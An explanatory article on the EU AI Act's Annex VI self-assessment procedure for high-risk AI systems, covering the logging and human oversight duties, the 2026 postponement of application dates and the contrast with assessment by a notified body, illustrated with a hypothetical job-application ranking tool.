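# Self-assessment under the EU AI Act: Annex VI, logging and human oversight

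## What the Act asks for, and the short answer

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job interview. A company that markets such a system must, among other things, build it to log its own operation automatically and to let people oversee it while it runs. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the company may assess for itself whether it has met those two requirements. Annex VI sets out this self-assessment procedure, called "internal control", in which no outside body takes part.

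The assessment demonstrates compliance but does not replace it. A company is in breach of the Act if nobody can oversee its system in practice, even if its documentation is complete. The assessment also does not cover the organisation that uses the system, which has its own duties on oversight and logs.

Suppose a software company develops a tool for ranking job applications and sells it under its own name to a large employer. The employer receives 200,000 applications a year, or about 800 each working day. The tool ranks them, and the employer's recruiters decide whom to interview. A person formally makes every decision, but the ranking will tend to determine which applications a recruiter reads at all. Whether recruiters would notice a bad ranking depends on their time, training and instructions. Before the first sale, the software company can assess whether the tool keeps usable logs and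 whether a recruiter is able to disregard a score, but not whether recruiters will do so.

### The terms, and the product law behind them

Under Article 3, the software company is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. The employer is the deployer, meaning whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged. One organisation can hold both roles. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so an employer that builds its own ranking tool takes on the provider's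 duties as well as the deployer's.

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III, whose areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Or it may be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a third-party check before sale. The ranking tool falls under Annex III as an employment system.

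Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15). Under Article 16, meeting those requirements and demonstrating conformity are separate duties. The provider must ensure that the system meets the requirements (point (a)), put it through the relevant conformity assessment before it reaches the market (point (f)), and demonstrate its conformity whenever a national authority makes a reasoned request (point (k)). A provider can therefore fulfil point (f) and still be in breach of point (a).

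Once the assessment is complete, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. This is the mark by which a provider indicates that its system conforms to Section 2 and to any other EU law that calls for the marking. Where the provider has assessed itself, the mark is its own statement about its own product. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, warn that the marking gives no protection against product liability. In their view, a completed assessment will often not justify the conclusion that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement. (All four work at the German Accreditation Body, though they do not write on its behalf.)

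A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Once its reference is published in the Official Journal, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. This matters a lot for human oversight because the wording of Article 14 is open. It requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", with measures commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A provider that assesses itself against those words alone has to decide what they mean as well as whether it has met them.

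Most of this system is older than the AI Act. It comes from the New Legislative Framework, a group of EU laws from 2008 and 2019 on how products reach the single market. In recital 9 of the Act, lawmakers undertook to make the rules on high-risk AI consistent with that framework. Lawmakers write general requirements into a product law and leave the technical detail largely to standards. The manufacturer puts its product through an assessment procedure, declares conformity, affixes the CE marking and may then sell the product throughout the Union. Market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can order their correction or withdrawal. The assessment procedures come from a common set of eight modules, lettered A to H. In module A the manufacturer works without any outside body, while several of the others require a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by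 a member state. Jacobs and colleagues report that the Commission, in its guide to the framework, advises lawmakers to choose the least onerous module that suits the product and its hazards.

The framework serves products such as lifts, toys and pressure equipment, where much of what makes the product safe is determined before it leaves the factory. Human oversight fits the framework less well. An inspector can check whether a machine has a guard, or whether a recruiter has a button to override a ranking, but the button is only part of what makes oversight effective. The rest depends on what happens at the employer's workplace after the sale.

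### Who bears which duty

Six articles carry most of the load on logging and oversight. They differ in how far a self-assessment touches them.

| Article | Duty | Who bears it | Does Annex VI reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Provider | Yes, directly |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it in use | Provider | Yes, directly |
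| 17 | Run a written quality management system | Provider | Yes, directly |
| 18 | Keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for 10 years | Provider | Only through the quality management system |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months | Provider | Only through the quality management system |
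| 26 | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months | Deployer | No |

The last column follows from the wording of *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. The provider verifies its quality management system (its written policies and procedures for compliance) against Article 17, and examines the technical documentation (the file on the system's design and testing) against Section 2 of Chapter III. Articles 12 and 14 are in Section 2, so the examination covers them. The provider also checks that the development process and the plans for monitoring the system after release match that documentation. This is the only procedure available for employment systems and everything else in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, because providers "shall follow" it under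 Article 43(2), in the copy published as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*.

Articles 18 and 19 are in Section 3 and mostly concern conduct after the assessment. On the day of the assessment, the ranking tool has no customers and hence no logs from real use. The provider can verify that its quality management system contains procedures for keeping records, which Article 17 requires, but not that anyone will follow them. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI involves only a one-time assessment of the quality management system. Annex VII, the procedure that uses a notified body, adds continuing surveillance. A provider using Annex VI could therefore adopt a six-month retention rule, pass its own assessment, and then breach Article 19 by deleting the logs after three months, even though its Annex VI file is in order.

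The self-assessment does not cover Article 26, which sets duties for the deployer rather than the provider. The employer may not even have bought the tool when the provider assesses it. The instructions for use connect the provider's part of oversight to the deployer's. The provider must describe its oversight measures there, including any it leaves to the deployer, and the deployer must use the system in accordance with those instructions. If the instructions tell recruiters to read a sample of low-ranked applications each week, a self-assessment can establish that the instruction exists and is sensible, but it provides no evidence of whether recruiters follow it.

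The logging duties in Articles 19 and 26 both apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The software company will probably hold the logs if it hosts the tool, and the employer will if it runs the tool on its own servers. At 200,000 applications a year and one record per application, six months of logs comes to about 100,000 records.

### When the duties begin

None of the six articles applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of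 the old dates. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain all the articles in the table, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. The delay is sixteen months for the first group and twelve for the second.

The recitals justify the delay by the lack of support for applying the requirements, rather than by their content. Standards were late, as were the common specifications and guidance that might have stood in for them. Member states were slow to establish their competent authorities and national frameworks for conformity assessment. The lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise implementation costs without justification, and said they meant to maintain the level of protection. The text confirms this for logging and oversight, as the amending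 regulation leaves Articles 12, 14, 18, 19 and 26 unchanged and alters Article 17 only to make its demands more proportionate to a provider's size. A provider that uses Annex VI needs no notified body, so the slow designation of such bodies is no obstacle to it. The lack of standards is an obstacle, because without them the provider has no agreed benchmark for checking its own work.

Under the new Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant starting date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The article sets a fixed deadline only for systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

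Recital 39 explains that once one unit of a given type and model has lawfully reached the market in time, the provider may go on selling further units of the same design without additional obligations or certification. Suppose the software company first sells its ranking tool in March 2027. A private employer that buys the identical tool in 2029 gets a product that never had to go through Annex VI. If the buyer is a city government and the tool is intended for such users, the 2030 date applies. If the company significantly changes the tool's design in 2028, it must comply in full, including the conformity assessment. People are likely to disagree about whether retraining the model on fresh hiring data is a significant change of design. The starting date is also likely to be disputed, though less so, because Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III" and the sections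 of that chapter apply from different dates. The natural reading is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Section 5 of the chapter, which covers harmonised standards, conformity assessment, the declaration of conformity and the CE marking, kept its original application date. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets a general application date of 2 August 2026 and lists exceptions, which do not include Section 5. The assessment rules have therefore applied since August 2026, well over a year before providers must assess anything.

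The recitals don't explain this mismatch, but its practical effect seems limited. Section 1 classifies systems as high-risk, Section 2 sets the requirements they are assessed against, and Section 3 obliges providers to have them assessed. Because all three are postponed, no provider of an Annex III system has to complete Annex VI before 2 December 2027. A customer who sees a finished file in mid-2027 is therefore looking at a voluntary assessment.

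Providers still cannot leave the work until December, because they must complete the assessment before the sale. A company that plans to launch a new ranking tool in January 2028 will do most of its preparation during 2027, before all the official guidance is out. For instance, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its template for the post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation the company must examine.

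## Deciding whether a system may be self-assessed

Article 43 determines which conformity assessment procedure a provider must follow, and it leaves the provider little choice. A provider must use Annex VI if its system is high-risk, does not belong to a product that another EU law already regulates, and is not biometric.

| Kind of system | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III use, but exempt under Article 6(3) | None; the provider documents and registers the exemption | No |
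| Annex I, Section A product (toys, lifts, medical devices and others) | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually |
| Annex I, Section B product (cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery) | The product's own law only; Article 43 does not apply | Depends on that law |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | Annex VI or VII if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise Annex VII | Yes, for now |
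| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Annex VI | No |

(Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards do not arrive.)

### Is the system high-risk?

Under Annex III, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider classifies the system itself, before the sale. Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. It does not seem to have done so by early December. The final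 guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from them.

In the European Commission's view, a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, because only the intended purpose matters and a human reviewer does not change it. Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status, so it cannot also exempt a tool from that status. One of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles the ranking tool, is software that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters, who remain free to override it. The Commission would still class it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision.

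Article 6(3) does exempt some systems whose use appears in Annex III. The provider has to show that the system's purpose is at least one of the following:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting university applications by level of study;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing a text that someone has drafted;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it (for example, finding anomalies in a teacher's grading);
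- preparing for an assessment, such as looking up the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

A provider that meets one of the conditions for exemption does not have to show separately that the remaining risk is low. But the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Software that scores or ranks applications goes beyond a procedural task, and software that recommends a specific outcome in a case goes beyond preparation. Human involvement can help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider cannot make a system exempt just by requiring human review.

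The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. Under the draft guidelines, for example, a tool that audits past hiring decisions for bias using anonymised data is exempt, but a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions while also evaluating the recruiters who made them is high-risk, because it profiles the recruiters. A provider also cannot obtain the exemption by dividing a system into modules that each look harmless. The Commission treats the modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it applies the same rule to AI agents that work together.

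In recruitment, the Commission would exempt some fairly modest tools, such as software that schedules interviews, confirms a lawyer's bar membership or files the contents of CVs in a searchable database. The draft guidelines describe the CV database as a narrow procedural task but cite point (d), which covers preparatory tasks. The slip matters a little because a provider has to register the condition it relies on.

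Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before release and register the system in the EU database. The European Commission expects the document to describe the intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council removed the summary of the provider's grounds and the list of member states where the system is available from the database entry. The draft guidelines encourage deployers to check the database before they buy. The entry still shows which condition the provider relies on, but no longer includes the provider's reasons. An authority can still demand the full assessment, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

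### Does another product law cover it?

Under Article 6(1), some regulated products and their safety components are also high-risk. A safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The software's purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, whereas software that only schedules the heating is not.

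For products in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment also covers the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council reworded this rule, Article 43(3), so that the assessment must also cover the quality management system under Article 17. The Annex VII rules on later surveillance of that system now apply too. Makers of these products can therefore face a continuing check that providers using Annex VI do not, although the recitals describe the change as a technical correction.

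The new wording also settles what happens when a system falls under both annexes. Software that triages emergency patients, for instance, falls under Annex III and may also be a medical device. If it is a device under Section A, its provider must use the medical device procedure rather than Annex VI.

Some product laws, including the one on toy safety, let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option when their product contains high-risk AI, and the reworded article makes clear that they need not hire a notified body only because of the AI. But they must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every requirement in Section 2, and no such set exists yet. If there is still none when the rules for products begin to apply in August 2028, a toy maker with a high-risk AI component will need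 a notified body.

Machinery no longer falls under this scheme because the amending regulation moved it from Section A to Section B, where most of the AI Act, including Article 43, does not apply. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Section 2, which includes logging and human oversight, and the provider's duties in Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. The list omits Article 26, so the Commission does not have to carry over the oversight duties of the company that runs the machine. The draft classification guidelines predate this change and still treat machinery as a Section A product.

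### Is it biometric?

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition. It excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be, such as a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport chip. If the same gate also searches for the face in a criminal database, the European Commission regards it as remote identification.

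Article 43(1) lets the provider of a biometric system choose between Annex VI and Annex VII if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to demonstrate compliance with Section 2. Annex VII, in which a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, is compulsory if:

- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
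- the provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist but the provider has not applied them;
- the Commission has published the standard's reference with a restriction, in which case Annex VII applies only to the restricted part.

Providers do not yet have standards they can apply for Section 2. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce them by April 2025, a deadline later extended to August 2025, but the bodies missed both dates. By 21 October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. That standard supports Article 17, which is in Section 3. Even if its reference were published in the Official Journal, it would not allow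 providers to use Annex VI, because Article 43(1) concerns standards for Section 2. Common specifications are also late, so a company planning to launch a biometric system in December 2027 will probably need a notified body.

The position will be less clear if the standards are published one at a time. If the Official Journal lists standards for logging and human oversight but none for data quality, a biometrics provider could argue that it may self-assess because it has applied every standard there is. Article 43(3) expressly requires product manufacturers to have applied standards "covering all requirements" in Section 2, but Article 43(1), which covers biometrics, does not use those words. The safer reading is that Annex VII remains compulsory until the standards cover all of Section 2, since otherwise a single standard would be enough to remove the outside check.

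A provider under Annex VII can normally choose its notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added another exception for systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the model's own developer or by a company in the same group. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is responsible for it. The Commission must entrust the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the provider pays that body directly. This exception excludes Annex I products, and systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III need no third-party assessment, so in practice it concerns biometrics. The AI Office has the same role for systems that are part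 of very large online platforms and search engines.

### Everything else in Annex III

Annex VI is the only procedure for points 2 to 8, which run from critical infrastructure to the administration of justice, even while there are no harmonised standards. Without those standards, the maker of a face identification system must use a notified body, while the maker of the ranking tool assesses its own system against the text of the Act alone.

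This is more permissive than much of ordinary product law. The European Commission's guide to product rules describes module A, the model for Annex VI, as meant for simple products that pose a low risk to the public. The laws on toys, machinery and radio equipment allow module A for certain products only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. According to the Commission, this condition prevents manufacturers from relying on internal control alone where the public interest needs further safeguards. The AI Act has no such condition for points 2 to 8, even though every system there is high-risk by definition.

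According to Recital 125, lawmakers limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but not with the kind of risks these systems pose. This reason concerns the supply of competent assessors, and it does not show that providers can assess themselves well.

The Commission can also change this arrangement under Article 43(6), by adopting a delegated act that moves any of the systems in points 2 to 8 to all or part of Annex VII. It must consider how well Annex VI has worked in preventing or reducing risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament or the Council can block such an act by objecting within three months, which either can extend by another three. The Commission had not used this power by July 2026, when the recitals of the amending regulation still described biometrics as the only part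 of Annex III that involves notified bodies.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system must go through a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if its current deployer continues to use it. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with Section 2 or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

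Changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The software company could document, for example, that its ranking tool updates itself every month from new hiring data, within stated limits on accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants. Updates within those limits would not need a new assessment, but an update that exceeded them or replaced the scoring model with a different kind probably would. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, and under Annex VI no outsider checks before the sale whether the description is too broad.

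Substantial modification also matters for older systems. A system from before the Act's starting date comes under the Act if it undergoes "significant changes", which Recital 177 treats as equivalent in substance to substantial modifications. This does not settle whether retraining counts, because a tool first sold in March 2027 may never have had an initial assessment in which its provider could have planned the retraining.

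A deployer or reseller that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider under Article 25 and must carry out the new assessment. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

### The supply of notified bodies

There seems to be no reliable public count of the notified bodies that member states have designated under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's overview of national implementation, last updated in June 2026, tracks the public authorities rather than the notified bodies. The rules on designation have applied since 2 August 2025.

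The European Parliament and Council evidently expected designation to take time. Under the reworded Article 43(3), notified bodies that already work under a Section A product law may assess the high-risk AI in those products if their existing notification included a check of their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This helps makers of lifts and medical devices but not providers of biometric systems, because no older product law has notified bodies that could assess them.

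A body that applies for designation must specify which systems it can assess, using codes in the new Annex XIV. Codes beginning with AIP refer to the product laws in Section A, and those beginning with AIB to the three kinds of biometric system. AIH codes describe the underlying technology, from rule-based expert systems to generative AI and agents, and are used in combination with the other codes. Annex XIV has no codes for points 2 to 8 of Annex III. If the Commission moved employment systems to Annex VII, it would probably have to add codes for them, and notified bodies would then have to obtain designation for those codes.

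### Four cases

The job-application tool is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers recruitment and selection. It evaluates people from their personal data, so it profiles them and cannot qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3). Because the tool is neither a regulated product nor a biometric system, the software company must use Annex VI, whether or not any standards exist by then.

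Stadium cameras that compare the faces of passing fans with a list of banned people perform remote biometric identification, so while standards are missing the provider must use Annex VII. It would need a notified body with the codes AIB 0201, for remote identification, and AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. If it built the system on its own general-purpose model, it would apply to the Commission instead. Whether the stadium may lawfully use the system is a separate question, which also depends on other law, including data protection law. If staff present themselves to a door camera that checks their faces against a list of authorised people, this is not remote identification in the Commission's view, and the system falls outside point 1(a).

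Providers normally cannot self-assess software that looks for tumours in scans, because it is usually a medical device in a class that requires a notified body. That makes it high-risk under Article 6(1), and its provider follows the medical device procedure, which includes the AI Act's requirements from 2 August 2028. The relevant codes are AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204.

A general-purpose agent is harder to place because it can be unclear who the provider is. For example, a vendor might sell an office agent that can read files and send email, and an employer might use it to sift job applications and propose a shortlist. That use is high-risk and falls under Annex VI, even if the vendor also developed the underlying model and the AI Office therefore supervises it. The European Commission's reading is that if the vendor presents the agent as suitable for a wide range of tasks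 and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of its intended purpose. The vendor must then complete Annex VI before selling the agent. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not help if the vendor's advertising shows the agent screening CVs.

If the vendor has clearly and consistently excluded such uses, an employer that has the agent sift candidates most likely changes its intended purpose and so becomes the provider. The employer must then carry out the Annex VI assessment for a system it did not build. The vendor's duty to cooperate and hand over documentation does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but it is uncertain how much an employer could demand under it after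 ignoring the vendor's exclusion. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Without the vendor's help, the employer may be unable to compile the technical documentation that Annex VI requires it to examine, and so could not lawfully use the agent this way.

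## Carrying out the Annex VI procedure

Annex VI contains four points, and inaccurate versions of them circulate online. For example, under the heading "Legal Text", INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure* gives a first point in which the provider "ensures and declares on its sole responsibility" that its system meets the requirements. That wording is not in Annex VI and closely resembles module A, the older procedure for simple products, which includes no check of a quality management system. A company that mistook module A for Annex VI would miss that check, one of the three it has to make.

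The official text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, has these four points:

1. The procedure consists of the three checks that follow.
2. The provider verifies that the quality management system it has set up meets Article 17's requirements.
3. The provider "examines the information contained in the technical documentation" to assess whether the system complies with the relevant requirements of Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15).
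4. The provider verifies that the system's design and development process, and its post-market monitoring under Article 72, match the technical documentation.

Annex VI prescribes no method for these checks, so each provider has to devise its own. Suppose the software company with the ranking tool is preparing in autumn 2027 for a launch in January 2028. It could proceed as follows.

### Point 2: the quality management system

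Article 17(1) lists thirteen elements that a quality management system must contain. The company's assessor first checks the written procedures against that list, then checks whether staff follow them. The second check is necessary because Article 17 requires the provider to put the system in place, and written procedures that nobody follows don't meet that requirement.

| Article 17(1) | Element | What the assessor could check for the ranking tool |
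|---|---|---|
| (a) | Strategy for regulatory compliance, including the handling of modifications | Who decides whether a change to the tool is substantial |
| (b) | Design, design control and design verification | Signed design reviews |
| (c) | Development, quality control and quality assurance | Code reviews and release approvals |
| (d) | Tests before, during and after development, and their frequency | The test calendar, and a report for each date on it |
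| (e) | Technical specifications and standards, or other means where standards fall short | The company's own written criteria for Articles 8 to 15 |
| (f) | Data management | The origin, labelling and storage of the past applications used for training |
| (g) | Risk management under Article 9 | The risk register and its latest review |
| (h) | Post-market monitoring under Article 72 | The monitoring plan and the person who will run it |
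| (i) | Reporting of serious incidents under Article 73 | A trial run of an incident report |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, customers and others | How a complaint from an employer reaches the engineers |
| (k) | Record-keeping | Whether staff can retrieve a document chosen at random |
| (l) | Resources, including security of supply | What happens if the cloud host or model supplier withdraws |
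| (m) | Accountability framework | A named person for each element above |

A missing element is a finding, and so is a procedure that staff do not follow. If the company's rules require a bias test every quarter and the assessor can find only one report for the year, element (d) is documented but not followed. The assessor can record this step by adding three columns to the same table, for the version of each document, the evidence examined and the conclusion, and then signing and dating it.

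Element (e) is unusually important while standards for logging and oversight are missing, because the company has to write down how else it will make sure that the tool complies. Under point 2, the assessor checks that such criteria exist, and under point 3, whether they are good enough and whether the tool meets them.

### Point 3: the technical documentation

Annex IV sets out what the file must contain, in nine parts:

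1. a general description of the system, including its intended purpose, version, user interface and instructions for use;
2. a detailed account of how the provider built and tested it, including its data, architecture, oversight measures and any changes planned in advance;
3. how it works in use, its limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes, and how people monitor and control it;
4. why the chosen performance metrics suit the system;
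5. the risk management system;
6. relevant changes the provider has made over the system's life;
7. the harmonised standards applied or, failing those, a detailed description of the solutions adopted to meet Section 2;
8. a copy of the EU declaration of conformity;
9. the arrangements for evaluating performance after release, including the post-market monitoring plan.

Part 8 cannot be complete when the examination begins, because the provider signs the declaration only after the assessment succeeds. The assessor should mark Part 8 as pending and close it last.

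The benchmark for the examination is Articles 8 to 15. Article 8 tells the provider to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The other seven articles deal with risk management, data, the documentation itself, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and finally accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of them contain several separate requirements, so a conclusion such as "Article 14: compliant" hides too much. It is better to split each article into individual requirements and give each its own row in a table that links it to the evidence. An invented row for the ranking tool might read:

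| Requirement | Design measure | Evidence in the file | Check | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(d): the overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output | A recruiter can move any candidate up or down, or switch off the ranking for a vacancy | Design specification, section 4.2; test report of 14 September 2027; instructions for use, section 6 | Assessor made 20 overrides on the release version; the tool saved 18 | The tool loses an override when two recruiters have the same vacancy open | Head of engineering to fix and retest by 15 October 2027 |

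The test report in this example would probably have recorded a pass, because the developers tested with one recruiter at a time. The assessor found the fault by using the tool, but point 3 only requires the provider to examine the information in the documentation. On a strict reading, the assessor could have accepted the September report without using the tool.

The assessor should record a finding when the file has no evidence for a requirement, or when the evidence concerns an earlier version of the tool or is too weak. Weak evidence is the hardest case to judge, because words such as "appropriate" and "effectively" set no threshold. Article 9(8) helps a little by requiring providers to test a high-risk system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have already defined. If the company chose its threshold after seeing the results, the assessor should record that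 as a finding even if the results look good.

The completed table is the main record of point 3. It should identify the exact version of the tool and include both open and closed findings, because later readers will have little reason to trust a table that shows no corrections.

### Point 4: whether practice matches the file

For point 4, the assessor compares the finished documents with records from development, such as code repositories, training records, change requests and minutes of design meetings. Suppose that, according to the file, the company trained the model on applications from 2022 to 2025, but the record of the final training run shows that engineers added data from 2026. This mismatch is a finding even if the newer data improved the tool, because every test report and bias analysis in the file may describe a different model from the one on sale.

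The check of post-market monitoring is more limited because, before launch, the company has no customers whose experience it could monitor. The assessor can still confirm that the monitoring plan matches the file, that the tool can produce the data the plan relies on, and that someone has time to review that data. For example, if the plan includes a monthly comparison of rankings between age groups but the tool will not receive applicants' ages, the assessor can establish before the first sale that the plan cannot work.

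The record for point 4 lists the items the assessor traced, each with its source, the matching passage in the file and the result. The assessor should also record how they chose the items.

### What Annex VI leaves out

Annex VI contains no rule on sampling. If engineers made 600 changes to the ranking tool during development, the assessor may trace all of them, thirty or none. If the assessor traces thirty at random and the file reflects every one, that is decent evidence that undocumented changes are not widespread. But even if there were 55 undocumented changes, a random sample of thirty would miss them all about one time in twenty. If the development team picked the thirty changes itself, the result would show very little.

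Annex VI does not require an independent assessor. The engineer who designed the override function is allowed to assess it, and in a small company perhaps will. The provider does not have to test the running system as part of the assessment, although Article 9 requires tests before release and Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include dated and signed test reports. The assessment has no expiry date, so a provider could still rely on a 2027 assessment in 2036 if the system has had no substantial modification.

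Of the items missing from the procedure, an assessment report probably matters most in practice. Annex VI does not require a report of what the provider examined and concluded, Annex IV does not list one, and Article 18 does not list one separately among the documents a provider must keep. A provider could therefore satisfy the letter of these provisions with a good technical file, a quality manual and a signed declaration, but no record of the reasoning that connects them. It would then struggle to show an authority that the assessment took place. The simplest remedy is for the provider's quality procedures to require an assessment report, which then becomes one of the quality management documents that Article 18 requires it to keep.

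### Who the auditor is

Under Annex VI, no auditor inspects the company before the sale, although people often speak of an "AI Act audit". Three kinds of reader may examine the file at different times, and they need different things from it.

The internal assessor is the first to review the system and has the best access to it. This person needs the material behind the file, including the repositories, failed tests and engineers' time, as well as permission to delay the launch. Choosing someone from outside the development team costs little and removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the assessor is still not independent of the company's interest in selling the system.

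An employer that wants to buy the ranking tool is entitled to the instructions for use, but the Act gives it no general right to read the technical documentation, so anything further depends on the contract. A careful buyer would request the declaration, the assessment report or a summary of it, the oversight test results and a list of known limitations, and would check that they all refer to the version on offer. The employer's lawyers will also want to know which oversight measures the software company has left to recruiters.

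A public authority may request evidence of conformity years later, perhaps after a rejected applicant complains. Under Article 21, the provider must answer a reasoned request with all the information and documentation necessary to demonstrate conformity, in a language the authority can easily understand, and give access to the logs under its control. The authority will probably trace one disputed ranking back to the version that produced it, then to the test report for that version and the person who approved it. This may be difficult if the company has organised its file only by article number.

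### How Annex VII differs

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the same two things as the provider under Annex VI. The European Commission's *Annex VII* is much longer than Annex VI, mainly because it regulates what the notified body may demand. The expiry dates in the last row come from Article 44.

| | Annex VI | Annex VII |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The provider | A notified body |
| Quality management system | Provider verifies it against Article 17 | Notified body assesses it against Article 17 and gives a reasoned decision |
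| Technical documentation | Provider examines it against Section 2 | Notified body examines it against Section 2 |
| Process and monitoring | Provider checks that they match the file | No matching point; surveillance audits cover the quality management system |
| Data | No rule | Full access to training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary |
| Tests | No rule | Notified body may require more evidence or tests, and runs its own if the provider's do not satisfy it |
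| The model | No rule | Access on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |
| Outcome | No prescribed document before the declaration | A certificate, or a refusal with detailed reasons |
| Later changes | Provider decides whether a change is a substantial modification | Provider reports relevant changes, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment |
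| After release | No further step | Periodic audits, each with a report, and possibly further tests |
| Expiry | None | After four years at most for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems |

The greatest difference is the power over tests. In the invented example above, a notified body that doubted the single-recruiter test could have told the software company to repeat it with several recruiters at once. If the notified body was not satisfied with the new test, it would have had to carry out an adequate one itself. An internal assessor can make the same request, but the company's management can refuse it.

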